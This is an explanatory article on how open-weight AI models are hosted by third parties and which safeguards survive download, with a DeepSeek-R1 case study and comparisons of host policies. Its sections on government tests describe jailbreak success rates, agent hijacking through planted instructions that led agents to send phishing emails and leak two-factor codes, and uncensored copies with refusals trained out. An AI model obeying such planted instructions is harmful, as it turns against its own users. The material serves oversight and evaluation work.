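# Third-party hosting of open-weight AI models without the developer's safeguards

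## How an open-weight model reaches its users

Third-party hosting of an open-weight AI model means an organisation other than the model's developer stores the model, runs it for customers, or supplies the software or hardware to run it. An open-weight model has trained parameters that others can download and run, whatever the licence. Meta, Google, OpenAI, Mistral, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have released such models. Outsiders can use a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, only as an online service.

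A company that runs its own closed model can monitor it for misuse, refuse customers or withdraw the model. When a developer publishes a model's weights, other organisations make those decisions for the copies they hold, and the user alone makes them for a copy on a private machine. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts open models only about 4.4 months behind closed ones, measured by the length of the tasks they can complete.

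### Weights and inference

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and computes how likely each possible token (a fragment of text) is to come next. The function contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training changes these numbers repeatedly until the predictions fit the training data and, in later stages, until the answers have the qualities the developer wants, which include declining some requests. When training ends, the developer saves the weights, which contain everything the model has learned, to files.

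Inference, which means running a trained model to produce outputs, requires no contact with the developer. A program loads the weights into memory and splits the user's text into tokens. It then computes the probabilities for the next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. The work is mostly multiplication, which graphics processing units (GPUs) do far faster than ordinary processors.

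In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) defines open weights as trained weights that anyone may download and run, and open source as weights plus the training data and code. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the account of its training data that the standard definition of open source requires. This difference hardly matters for hosting, because running a model requires only the weights and a few small accompanying files.

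### From upload to application

Google DeepMind's release of Gemma 4 31B in April 2026 followed the usual path. The developer's description, *Gemma 4 31B*, lists 30.7 billion parameters and an Apache 2.0 licence, which lets others copy, modify and sell the model. Google DeepMind published a pre-trained version and a second one trained further to follow instructions. Most applications use the second.

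The path starts at a model hub, a site where people upload, find and download model files. The largest is Hugging Face. Google's upload of *gemma-4-31B-it* there takes up 62.6 gigabytes (GB), nearly all of it in two files of weights. The rest are small files that specify the model's architecture, how to split text into tokens and how to format a conversation the way the model learned in training. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026), a study of local inference software, stresses that weights are useful only with registries, metadata, suitable file formats, conversion scripts and programs to run them. Because Hugging Face supplies or connects so many of these, the study describes it as close to an "obligatory passage point" for open models.

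Size decides who can run the files, and a simple rule gives it:

bytes for the weights = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Google published Gemma at 16 bits per parameter, so the weights take up 30.7 billion × 16 ÷ 8 = 61.4 billion bytes, or 61.4 GB. The upload is about 1.2 GB larger, possibly because Google's total leaves out the roughly 550 million parameters in the part of the model that processes images. A good consumer graphics card has 24 or 32 GB of memory, too little to hold this file.

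Quantisation reduces the memory a model needs by storing its parameters with fewer bits. At 4 bits, each parameter can take only sixteen values, and small groups of parameters share a scaling factor that sets the range of those values. By the rule, Gemma then needs 15.4 GB. Actual requirements are somewhat higher, and Unsloth, a company that publishes quantised models, recommends 17 to 20 GB of memory for the 4-bit version. The scaling factors take up space, and makers often keep the most sensitive parts at their original precision, as FriendliAI did with the image encoder, embedding layer and output layer of its 4-bit Gemma. A running model also needs memory beyond its weights, and the amount grows with the length of the conversation. Some models remain too large for a home computer even after quantisation. Mistral's Large 4, released in October 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open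 weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*), would still take up about 500 GB at 4 bits.

Third parties make most quantised copies. Unsloth's *gemma-4-31B-it-GGUF* offers Google's model in more than twenty quantised sizes, from 8.5 to 35 GB, alongside a full 16-bit copy. The hub's family tree on the page for Atomic Chat's *Gemma 4 31B*, a competing set of files, shows 255 quantised versions of Google's upload. A user who wants a Gemma model that fits on a laptop will therefore probably download it from someone other than Google.

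A quantised copy usually keeps the refusals of the original model. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) tested older and smaller models on the English part of MultiJail, a collection of harmful requests. Gemma-7B-Instruct answered safely 92.9% of the time at full precision and between 92.4% and 93.7% of the time under four quantisation methods. Under a fifth method, almost every answer was invalid. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 83.3% to 80.6% under one method, which is less than the standard deviation of the measurements.

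The host then runs inference software, which loads the weights and answers requests. Hosts commonly use vLLM or SGLang, and llama.cpp does much the same job on personal computers. Google's upload page gives commands for vLLM and SGLang. With vLLM, one command installs the software and another downloads the model and starts a server. The server accepts requests in the format OpenAI created for its own models, so an application written for OpenAI's service can switch to it by changing little more than the server address. The commands start only the model, without a filter on its inputs or outputs.

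An inference host is a company that runs a model on its own or rented hardware and sells access to the outputs. Microsoft's *gemma-4-31B-it* (2026), an entry in the company's cloud catalogue, offers Google's model on vLLM. The customer receives a web address and a secret token, and uses the token to send prompts to the address. The company that lists a model may not be the one that runs it. In Microsoft's second entry for the same model, *FW Gemma 4 31B IT*, another firm, Fireworks AI, runs the model. Microsoft warns buyers that their data will leave its systems and that different compliance rules will apply.

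A router adds one more organisation, which passes a user's request to one of several inference hosts through a single account. OpenRouter's *Google: Gemma 4 31B* page lists 15 hosts for the model, with prices from about 8 to 75 cents per million input tokens. The customer can ask for the cheapest host, the fastest or a balance of the two, and can select or exclude particular hosts. If a host fails, the router sends the request to the next one. DeepInfra runs a copy quantised to 8 bits, and one of the 15 hosts does not support calls to outside tools. Two requests sent a minute apart under the same model name may go to different companies, which may run different copies of the weights and apply different rules.

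Hugging Face is both a hub and a router. Its *Inference Providers* service lets a customer use 18 listed hosts with a single token, and picks the fastest available host unless the customer chooses otherwise.

The last link in the chain is the application, such as a chatbot, a coding assistant or a customer-service tool. Its users may never learn which model or host produced an answer. Companies further up the chain also know less about the users. The application's developer may know them by name, but the router has a contract with that developer, and the host has a contract with the router.

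### Running the model without an inference host

Self-hosting means running a model on hardware one owns or rents, without an inference host. The simplest form uses a local runner, a program that downloads a model and runs it on the user's own computer. Ollama, a popular local runner, downloads and starts Gemma 4 31B with a single command. Its standard download is a quantised copy of 19 to 20 GB, so the user doesn't have to choose a file format or numerical precision. Ollama's catalogue also includes a cloud version of the model, which runs on Ollama's servers. The command for that version differs by only one word, but a customer who picks it is using an inference host.

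People without a suitable computer can rent AI chips by the hour through a GPU rental marketplace, often from one of many independent owners. The renter gets control of a machine, downloads the weights from a hub and starts the inference software. More managed services handle the installation. Hugging Face's *Model Catalog*, for example, pairs open models with an inference program and a GPU at a stated price, so a customer can run Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B on a single rented Nvidia card without setting up the program or the GPU. On a bare rented machine, as on a home computer, whoever starts the model decides which copy to load and whether to put a filter in front of it.

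### Safeguards in the weights and safeguards around them

Developers of closed models rely on several protections at once. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this defence-in-depth and justifies it with the finding that sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. Publishing the weights separates the protections trained into the model from those that run outside it, such as input and output filters.

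Weight-level safeguards are protections trained into the model, so anyone who copies the weights copies them too. Refusals are a familiar example. Another is removing dangerous material from the training data, since a model has trouble explaining what it never learned. Google DeepMind filtered Gemma 4's training data for child sexual abuse material, some personal information, and quality and safety more generally. It then ran its safety tests with all external filters off, which is the right way to test an open model because downloaders receive the model without those filters. It reports "minimal policy violations" but gives no rate.

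Service-level safeguards are protections placed around a running model, and they aren't included when someone downloads its weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a developer can do while it hosts a model itself: monitor use, limit the rate of requests, detect odd activity, investigate abuse, revoke access, update the safeguards and shut the model down. The developer can do none of these with a downloaded copy. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, learned from outside testers that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm, and went back to the old one. It can't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download from Hugging Face more than three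 million times a month.

A new host can replace some of the developer's missing safeguards, sometimes with tools that developers release. Google DeepMind's *ShieldGemma 2* belongs to a family of small models that judge whether text or images break a set of safety policies. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety* labels both the user's input and the model's response, and can apply the host's own policy. These filters are downloadable models, but the protection is still service-level because it works only where someone runs the filter alongside the main model. Casper and colleagues describe such tools as valuable to release but trivial for anyone with the weights to disable.

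Safeguards built into a model's weights remain after download, but anyone who has the weights can train them further. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough further training on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model, so the realistic aim is to make doing so burdensome. In the research they review, filtering a whole scientific field out of the training data tends to leave a lasting gap in a model's abilities, whereas filtering aimed at toxicity or willingness to comply does not. The first kind of filtering reduced models' knowledge of biological risks in several studies, but one attempt with gpt-oss had no useful effect.

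Modified copies with refusals reduced or removed, known as uncensored models, are common. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found 3,471 original uncensored models on Hugging Face from January 2024 to early March 2026, and 8,164 quantised repackagings, an average of 2.4 for each original. The figures count uploads rather than distinct sets of weights, and the search relied largely on keywords and the accounts of known producers, so it would miss models whose makers do not advertise the change. The repackaging matters more for hosting than the total, because the copies are spread across different accounts, formats and sites and remain when a hub deletes the original. 10a Labs also found 1,643 software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend uncensored models. It classed a quarter of them as explicitly malicious and judged the purpose of the rest ambiguous.

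The developer can still try to track its model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes methods for inferring which base model a variant comes from, and watermarks that stay in the weights when the model is modified. These help the developer identify a copy but don't allow it to recall one.

### What each organisation can see

Whoever handles a copy next therefore controls it, and each kind of organisation handles something different. The table describes the usual arrangement for each kind. A company with two roles, such as Hugging Face or Ollama, belongs in a different row for each service.

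| Organisation | Prompts and outputs | Customer's identity | Which model runs | What it could detect or stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model hub | Neither | Uploaders' accounts; downloaders' accounts where it requires a login | Sees which files people download, but not whether or where they run them | Can find, restrict or delete an upload; cannot reach copies that people already have |
| Inference host | Both | Account and payment details of the direct customer, which may be a router or an application | Yes | Can filter prompts and outputs, notice patterns of misuse, suspend an account or withdraw a model |
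| Router | Both, in transit | Account and payment details of the direct customer, but not always the application's users | Yes, and which host runs it | Can screen requests, close an account, or drop a model or host |
| Local runner | The program processes both on the user's computer; its maker ordinarily receives neither | Usually little, since local use needs no paid account | The maker can count downloads from its own catalogue, but not files from elsewhere | Can remove a model from the catalogue; cannot watch or halt use on a private machine |
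| GPU rental marketplace | Ordinarily neither, though the owner of a machine may have technical means to inspect it | Account and payment details of the renter | Ordinarily no; sees the hardware, the hours and the volume of traffic | Can check renters, act on complaints and end a rental; has little basis for judging content |

An organisation that can see a prompt does not necessarily store it. By default, OpenRouter stores only metadata, such as token counts and response times, and not prompts or responses. It does screen requests in transit for child sexual abuse material, and may keep what it flags for review and reporting. The hosts it sends requests to have their own retention rules, ranging from no routine storage to storage for a set period. According to Hugging Face's *Security & Compliance* page, the company keeps debugging logs from its router for up to 30 days but does not store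 requests or responses. It says it also does not store this content for models that customers run on hardware they rent from it.

These privacy rules limit what a host or router can detect. A filter can block a single obviously harmful request without storing anything. But a company needs some record of earlier questions to notice that a customer has split a harmful project into many innocent-looking ones. If a router spreads those questions over several hosts, each host receives only some of them.

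The effect of blocking a customer also depends on where that customer can go next. An inference host's marginal risk is the additional harm expected with the host in business, compared with a situation in which the same people had to run the model themselves, find another host or do without.

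## DeepSeek-R1: one model, many hosts

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and DeepSeek rated it on par with OpenAI's closed reasoning model, o1. Several companies soon hosted the same weights under their own rules, so the case helps distinguish behaviour that comes with the weights from behaviour that depends on the host.

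### From DeepSeek's servers to other companies'

DeepSeek (2025) released R1 on its website and through its API on the same day it published the weights. The release entry in its Hugging Face repository has the same date. DeepSeek therefore had no period as the only host in which it could watch for misuse before copies spread. The MIT licence let any company change or sell the model.

Microsoft added R1 to Azure AI Foundry, its cloud catalogue of more than 1,800 models, on 29 January 2025, nine days after the model's release (*DeepSeek R1 is now available on Azure AI Foundry and GitHub*, 2025). Developers could also try it for free on GitHub, which Microsoft owns (Thurrott, *Microsoft Makes DeepSeek's R1 Available Via Azure AI Foundry and GitHub*).

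R1 is far too large for a home computer, but DeepSeek released six smaller models alongside it, made by distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a large one. DeepSeek rated the two largest, with 32 billion and 70 billion parameters, on par with OpenAI's o1-mini. At 4 bits per parameter, the weights of the 32-billion-parameter model take up about 16 GB, so they fit on a good consumer graphics card. The distilled models are separate from R1, so safety tests of R1 are weak evidence about them. DeepSeek also allowed customers to train on the outputs of its API, so others could make more distilled models.

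Later DeepSeek models spread at a similar pace. R1-0528, a revision named for 28 May 2025, was on Azure by 6 June, again nine days later. *DeepSeek-R1-0528 is now available on Azure AI Foundry* (Moneypenny, 2025) reported fourfold growth in deployments compared with the original R1 in under 36 hours. DeepSeek V3.1 received 97.5 million queries through OpenRouter in its first four weeks, according to *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025). DeepSeek had released its V4 generation by April 2026, and the inference host Baseten now advertises V4 Flash, a model from that generation.

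The delay can disappear if the developer helps. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, gives hosts test models before a release so they can check their systems, as it explains in *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*.

### R1 inside and outside DeepSeek's app

DeepSeek decides who may have an account on its app, what data to store and which answers to block, but Microsoft makes those decisions for R1 on Azure.

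On 29 January, the day of Microsoft's announcement, the security company Wiz disclosed that it had found a DeepSeek database open to the internet, containing chat histories and secret keys (Axios, 2025, *DeepSeek's models are easier to manipulate than U.S. counterparts, research finds*). The exposure was a failure of DeepSeek's own service and did not affect copies of R1 on other companies' machines.

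Filtering also varied by host. Foley (2025) reported in *Microsoft makes DeepSeek R1 model available via Azure AI Foundry and GitHub* that Microsoft told customers R1 on Azure came with automated red teaming, content safety integration and security scanning. Red teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses, does not fix them. The content safety integration is a service-level safeguard, so someone who downloaded R1 from Hugging Face did not get it.

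Political censorship, by contrast, remained when others ran the model. The US government's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek models found that V3.1 repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party talking points in 5% of English answers and 12% of Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3% for US models. The evaluators ran the weights themselves, without any DeepSeek filter, so Ticong reasonably concludes that the pattern is in the model.

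Perplexity, which runs an AI search service, decided to retrain R1 before using it. Its staff wrote that they could not use the model's reasoning without first reducing its bias and censorship, eWeek reported. The directory There's An AI For That, in its entry for the retrained model, *R1 1776*, dates it to 18 February 2025, 29 days after DeepSeek released R1. The entry says Perplexity identified about 300 censored topics, collected about 40,000 user prompts on them in several languages, and trained R1 further on answers that addressed the questions directly.

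To check the result, Perplexity assembled more than 1,000 test questions on sensitive subjects. Human annotators and other language models judged how often R1 1776 evaded a question or gave a sanitised answer, according to the model's description, *R1 1776*. Perplexity also tested mathematics and reasoning to check that the retraining had not damaged them. None of these tests measured whether the model became more willing to help with dangerous requests, such as writing malware. Perplexity was removing refusals it considered illegitimate, but the makers of uncensored models use further training to remove refusals of dangerous requests too.

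Perplexity sold access to R1 1776 through its Sonar service and published the weights. OpenRouter's *R1 1776* page lists it as a separate model. Customers could at least tell from the new name that they were not getting DeepSeek's original.

### Government tests of Chinese open-weight models

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, published a comparison of DeepSeek and American models in September 2025. It tested three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. The press release is openly partisan, with a cabinet secretary declaring that American AI "dominates", but the safety results are specific enough to assess separately.

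CAISI measured two weaknesses, jailbreaking and agent hijacking. In a jailbreak, the user words a request to get past the model's refusals. With a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the US models. CAISI considered R1-0528 the most secure of the three DeepSeek models. An agent is a model that carries out tasks with tools such as email. In agent hijacking, an attacker turns an agent against its user by planting instructions in material that the agent reads. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow the planted instructions than those running on leading US models. In simulations, they sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. In one such task, according to Ticong, a DeepSeek R1 agent tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, against 4% for US models.

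CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on its own machines instead of testing the company's service. It could not do the same with GPT-5 or Opus 4, whose weights are not public. It therefore compared DeepSeek's weights alone with models served by their developers, possibly with filters. The comparison fairly shows what a developer gets by self-hosting R1 instead of buying access to GPT-5, but it is a poor measure of how well each company trained its model to refuse. The results for gpt-oss, which has public weights, would make a cleaner comparison, but CAISI's headline figures combine the US models.

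Two later CAISI evaluations dealt mainly with capability. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, it also measured censorship and found that the model's answers agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English. In April 2026 CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on cloud GPUs and placed it about eight months behind the leading US models. CAISI reported no jailbreak or hijacking results for V4 Pro.

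Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, tested V4 Pro's built-in safeguards and bypassed them with 98 to 100% success in every area they tried, including cyberattacks, terrorism, and chemical and biological weapons. A public jailbreak written for V4 Pro's predecessor worked unchanged. More than a year after R1's release, a host that served DeepSeek's newest weights without a filter therefore had little protection against a determined user.

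Other Chinese developers have done better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers what was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June 2026. CAISI tried 31 public hijacking attacks and never hijacked the model, even with the best attack for each situation. GLM-5.2 also refused most of 30 plainly malicious requests about hacking, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused when CAISI had it work as an agent on ten tasks that involved building exploits for the software engine inside the Chrome browser, with no malicious purpose stated. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the US models did. CAISI treats these results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because anyone with the weights can remove the refusals.

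Moonshot opened Kimi K3 to users on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, a gap that DeepSeek had not left with R1. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested K3 before the planned weight release and published their findings on 23 July. According to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the safeguards did not stop K3 from attempting to develop exploits or attack a simulated company network. It completed the 32-step network attack in one of ten attempts. Moonshot's hosting limited which tests the institutes could run, a restriction that public weights remove.

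### How a host can change a model without retraining it

*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) compares hosted copies of open-weight models and concludes that customers need to know more about a service than the model's name. Hosts choose their own numerical precision, software, length limits and safety filters.

Precision is the easiest of these to advertise. *Forty Questions* (2026) reports that hosts on OpenRouter declare 16, 8 or 4 bits or give no figure, and that their prices for the same model differ by as much as thirty times. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) found that two services with the same precision label could differ sharply in accuracy. Some were nearly normal on a knowledge test, noticeably worse at programming and useless at multi-step problems, so a quick check with factual questions would have missed the fault.

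A host can also make errors in the prompt template, the set of markers that separate system instructions, user messages and tool results. The model can make mistakes if the format differs from the one used in training. A contributor to vLLM ran into this while trying to reproduce the tool use of Moonshot's Kimi K2. The write-up, *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, advises people to use copies of the model with corrected templates, a fix that required no change to the weights.

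Results also depend on the settings for picking each token. Temperature controls how often the program picks a less likely token, and top-p excludes the least likely ones. When users complained of odd benchmark scores for Kimi K2 Thinking, Moonshot traced a large share of the cases to wrong settings of this kind. In response, it fixed temperature at 1.0 and top-p at 0.95 for the model's thinking mode on its own API, but it can't enforce those values on anyone else's.

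The combined effect can be large. *Token Arena* (2026) compares 19 services that run OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and reports that the best and worst differ by 4.8 points on a general measure of quality and by 9.5 points on a mathematics competition.

### Checking which model a host is running

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a way for a customer to detect such changes from the answers alone. The customer sends the same prompts to the host and to a reference copy of the weights, and collects several answers from each. Even two runs of an unaltered model give different answers, so the test asks whether answers from the two sources differ more than answers from the same source do. For any two answers to a prompt, it counts the positions at which they have the same character, and then combines the averages:

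distance = average match within the reference + average match within the host − 2 × average match between the two

If both sources run the same model with the same settings, the three averages should be about equal and the distance close to zero. The test flags a host when the distance is larger than chance would plausibly produce. In trials with models that the researchers had quantised or watermarked themselves, a similar test had a median detection rate of 77.4%, using an average of ten answers per prompt.

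In the summer of 2024 they applied the method to 31 services from nine companies, covering four of Meta's Llama models. They flagged a service only if it differed from Meta's weights at both 32-bit and 16-bit precision. Eleven did: all four of Perplexity's, three of Amazon's, two of Groq's, and one each from Fireworks and Replicate. Every service they tested from Microsoft, DeepInfra, Together and Anyscale passed. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together. Perplexity's version of the smallest Llama 3 model was about as far from Meta's weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

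A failed test does not show what caused the failure. When the researchers asked Perplexity's Llama to continue a passage about a book of interviews, all three printed answers named the same publisher and year, while the reference copy's answers varied. The host may have narrowed the choice of tokens, but the answers don't prove it. Only Fireworks and Together disclosed any technique that could alter the answers. *DiFR* (2025), which checks a host's choice of tokens against a reference copy, found that several hosts of Llama 3.1 8B, including DeepInfra, diverged from the reference. It notes that either heavy quantisation or a harmless difference in template could explain a high divergence score.

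Moonshot has a commercial reason to monitor other hosts, since it also sells access to Kimi and gets blamed when another host runs the model badly. Its first checking tool compared how hosts handled tool calls, the structured requests through which a model uses other software. Moonshot announced in *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* that performance was inconsistent across hosts. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* guide, the tool replays a fixed set of conversations and compares the timing and content of the model's tool calls with those from Moonshot's own API.

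The successor, which Moonshot released with Kimi K2.6, has six parts. One checks that the host enforces the right settings, and the others test reading text in images, visual reasoning, mathematics with long answers, tool calls and programming. Moonshot publishes target scores from its own API, such as 98.4% on the mathematics test, and says a full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. It found a "widespread" gap between its own API and those of other hosts, and plans to rank hosts publicly.

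None of the six parts measures refusals, and neither did Gao and colleagues, who used prompts from Wikipedia, a programming test and a collection of ordinary instructions. Their method could still catch a host that had quietly retrained a model. When they fine-tuned a small Llama model on 1,000 examples, the test detected the change more than half the time after a single pass through the data, even when the data was unrelated to the test prompts. A host that served R1 1776 under R1's name might therefore be discovered, but the customer would learn only that the model was different, not that it refused less.

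Testing a model's accuracy is a poor substitute for testing its safety directly. *Silent Alarm* (2026) reviews earlier work on quantisation and reports that quantising a model usually weakens its safety but can also make it refuse more. A host could pass Moonshot's mathematics test and still answer harmful requests at a different rate from Moonshot's own service.

CAISI measures refusals on its own copy of a model. For GLM-5.2, it chose the 8-bit version because Z.ai appears to serve that version, reproduced two of the developer's published scores to rule out errors in its setup, and added no filters. It did not query Z.ai's API or any other host's, and it warns that tests of those services could give different results, especially on security and safeguards.

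## Safety rules at commercial inference hosts

A company that hosts an open-weight model can replace some of the developer's missing safeguards, or it can serve the weights alone and rely on a contract. The contract shows what the host forbids and what it reserves the right to do, but it is weak evidence of what the host does in practice.

Amazon Bedrock, the model service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), sells both closed and open-weight models. AWS sets out Bedrock's monitoring rules in *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, an undated page that was online on 4 November 2026 in the edition for AWS's European cloud. Together AI and DeepInfra are smaller hosts that mainly run open-weight models. Together AI updated its terms of service on 19 May 2026, and DeepInfra's *Terms of Service* (2026) date from 15 October. OpenRouter's *Terms of Service* (2026) cover its router and date from 31 August.

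The table compares these documents, together with the companies' pages on data handling. "Not stated" means the company does not address the point in these sources, though it may do so elsewhere.

| | Amazon Bedrock | Together AI | DeepInfra | OpenRouter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden uses | Whatever AWS's terms or the model developer's policies forbid | Unlawful, libellous, obscene or pornographic material; material harmful to minors; encouraging crime | Illegal, fraudulent or deceptive use; malware; settings where a failure could kill or injure | Illegal use; anything the model's own terms forbid; jailbreaking without permission |
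| Filters | Checks images for child sexual abuse material; other filters optional | Not stated | Not stated | Screens for child sexual abuse material and malware |
| Abuse monitoring | AWS "may use" automated detection | Reserves the right to monitor use | May keep records to detect and investigate abuse | Its systems flag unauthorised jailbreaking, according to the terms |
| Stored prompts, open-weight models | Suspected child sexual abuse images | None if the customer turns storage off | None after processing, with exceptions that include abuse | None by default, with exceptions; each host has its own rules |
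| Identity | An AWS account with a contact email | Email and billing details; minimum age 13 | Email for invoices; minimum age not stated | Email or other contact details; minimum age 18 |
| Payment | Not stated | Prepaid balance from a valid payment method | Monthly invoice, by wire transfer or another agreed method | Prepaid credits from $5, through Stripe or in cryptocurrency |
| Grounds for suspension | Breaking the rules or ignoring AWS's questions | Breach, credible risk of harm, or legal duty | Breach, non-payment, security or legal risk, or an official order | Any reason or none, including a request from the model's provider |

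### The written rules

An acceptable use policy lists the uses that a developer or host forbids. Together's is the broadest on content, since it covers obscene material and anything that encourages a crime, but it does not name weapons, cyberattacks or other specific dangers. DeepInfra's mentions weapons systems once, in a list of settings where a software failure could kill someone, alongside aircraft navigation and life support. That clause protects DeepInfra if its service breaks down. The company's general ban on illegal use would cover a customer's question about how to build a weapon if the question was part of something illegal.

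Together AI, DeepInfra and OpenRouter all make the customer responsible for obeying the model's own terms. How much this adds to the host's rules depends on the model's licence. Gemma 4's Apache 2.0 licence and R1's MIT licence contain no list of forbidden uses, so customers who use those models have only the host's rules to follow. Closed models usually come with more restrictions. For example, AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* requires Bedrock customers who use Claude to follow Anthropic's usage policy as well.

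None of the four companies mentions uncensored models in these documents. Their rules restrict what customers do but don't limit which models the company may offer, so a host could sell access to a model with its refusals removed without breaking its own terms.

They also ask for little proof of identity. A know-your-customer check establishes who a customer is before or during service, as a bank does when someone opens an account. The terms of DeepInfra, OpenRouter and Together AI require no such check, although OpenRouter can demand further information to confirm that a customer is complying with a model's terms. OpenRouter also forbids using false identities or multiple accounts to get around its limits. But when someone buys $5 of credit with cryptocurrency, OpenRouter may have little more than an email address and a wallet to check.

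Fireworks AI, which runs Gemma for Microsoft's catalogue, appears to have similar rules. ConductAtlas' *Acceptable Use Policy*, an entry in a database of company terms, lists a prohibited-content clause at Fireworks and finds such clauses at 286 of 352 platforms. ConductAtlas dates Fireworks' terms to 10 July 2026. A language model wrote these records and no person read them, so they suggest but do not prove what the contract contains.

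Companies disclose much less about enforcement than about rules. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) reports on a 2023 review of ten leading developers. All ten disclosed which uses they permitted and prohibited, but only three disclosed how they enforced their policy, and only two gave users any justification when they enforced it. The review is old and covers developers rather than hosts, but none of the four services in the table reports in these documents how many accounts it has suspended or how many requests it has blocked.

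### Filters and monitoring

On Bedrock, AWS checks images that customers send or generate for child sexual abuse material. It may block the request, have someone review the image, and report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such reports. For most other harms, filtering is up to the customer, who can set up Guardrails, Amazon's configurable filters. *AWS Bedrock Guardrails Detected Multiple Violations by a Single User*, a detection rule from the security software company Elastic, alerts the customer's own security team when one user repeatedly violates the guardrails in a session. The rule works only after the customer has configured Guardrails.

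On its security blog, AWS describes the models on Bedrock as inherently designed to prevent harmful outputs and presents input filters as something customers can add. This approach is reasonable for a model that refuses reliably, but it would offer little protection with a model like DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose built-in safeguards Struppek and colleagues bypassed almost every time. Microsoft, by contrast, advertised a content safety integration as part of R1 on Azure.

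AWS treats open and closed models from the same developer differently. When a customer uses OpenAI's closed models on Bedrock, a classifier (a small model that labels text) flags suspicious traffic. AWS keeps the flagged traffic for up to 30 days and runs automated checks on it for abuse. It exempts OpenAI's open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, from this rule, along with two safety classifiers that OpenAI built from them. AWS has a stricter rule for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. It keeps all traffic for up to 30 days, and its staff may read what the classifier flags. AWS does not pass the stored text to either developer.

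AWS gives no reason for exempting gpt-oss. The closed models are more capable, which might alone justify closer monitoring. Bargaining power is another likely explanation, since Anthropic can withhold a closed model from a host that won't monitor it, but OpenAI can't do the same to a host that downloads gpt-oss. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic imposed 30-day retention on business customers who want its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Other hosts have to comply too. DigitalOcean's *AI Data Privacy* says the cloud provider applies a mandatory 30-day retention period to Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2.

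A host can still choose to monitor open-weight models, and Google does. OpenRouter sorts the services behind it by how they treat prompts, and labels those that may keep prompts and responses only to prevent abuse "Safety Retention". Since 18 October 2026, Google has required this retention for its own models on Vertex, its cloud service, where it may keep prompts for up to 90 days if its classifiers flag them. OpenRouter also gives open-weight models on Vertex as an example of Safety Retention. Users of these models may therefore be monitored more closely than users of gpt-oss on Bedrock.

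### What a no-retention promise protects and prevents

Under zero data retention, a host deletes prompts and answers once it has processed the request. Text that a host never stored can't leak as DeepSeek's chat histories did. Staff can't read it later, a court can't order the host to produce it, and the host can't train a model on it. Without these protections, a hospital or law firm may not be allowed to use a host at all.

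A host that keeps its promise not to retain prompts can still filter each one while processing it. OpenRouter, for example, planned to extend its screening for child sexual abuse material to zero-retention requests on 27 October 2026.

A host that does not store prompts and outputs lacks the history that would reveal a harmful project split across several requests. Suppose a customer asks how a certain industrial controller checks commands, returns a week later for code that sends those commands, and then asks how to make network traffic less conspicuous. A maintenance engineer might ask any one of these questions, but a reviewer who saw all three might well suspend the account. Missing records also make it harder to investigate complaints. If a victim produces a threatening message that came from a hosted model, the host has no logs to search for the account that generated it. The host also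 cannot collect the requests its filter missed and use them to improve the filter.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes the same limit in the company's existing zero-retention checks. Anthropic responded to this limit by keeping the data. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* reports that Anthropic expected this to be unpopular but considered it essential for detecting coordinated attacks spread over many requests.

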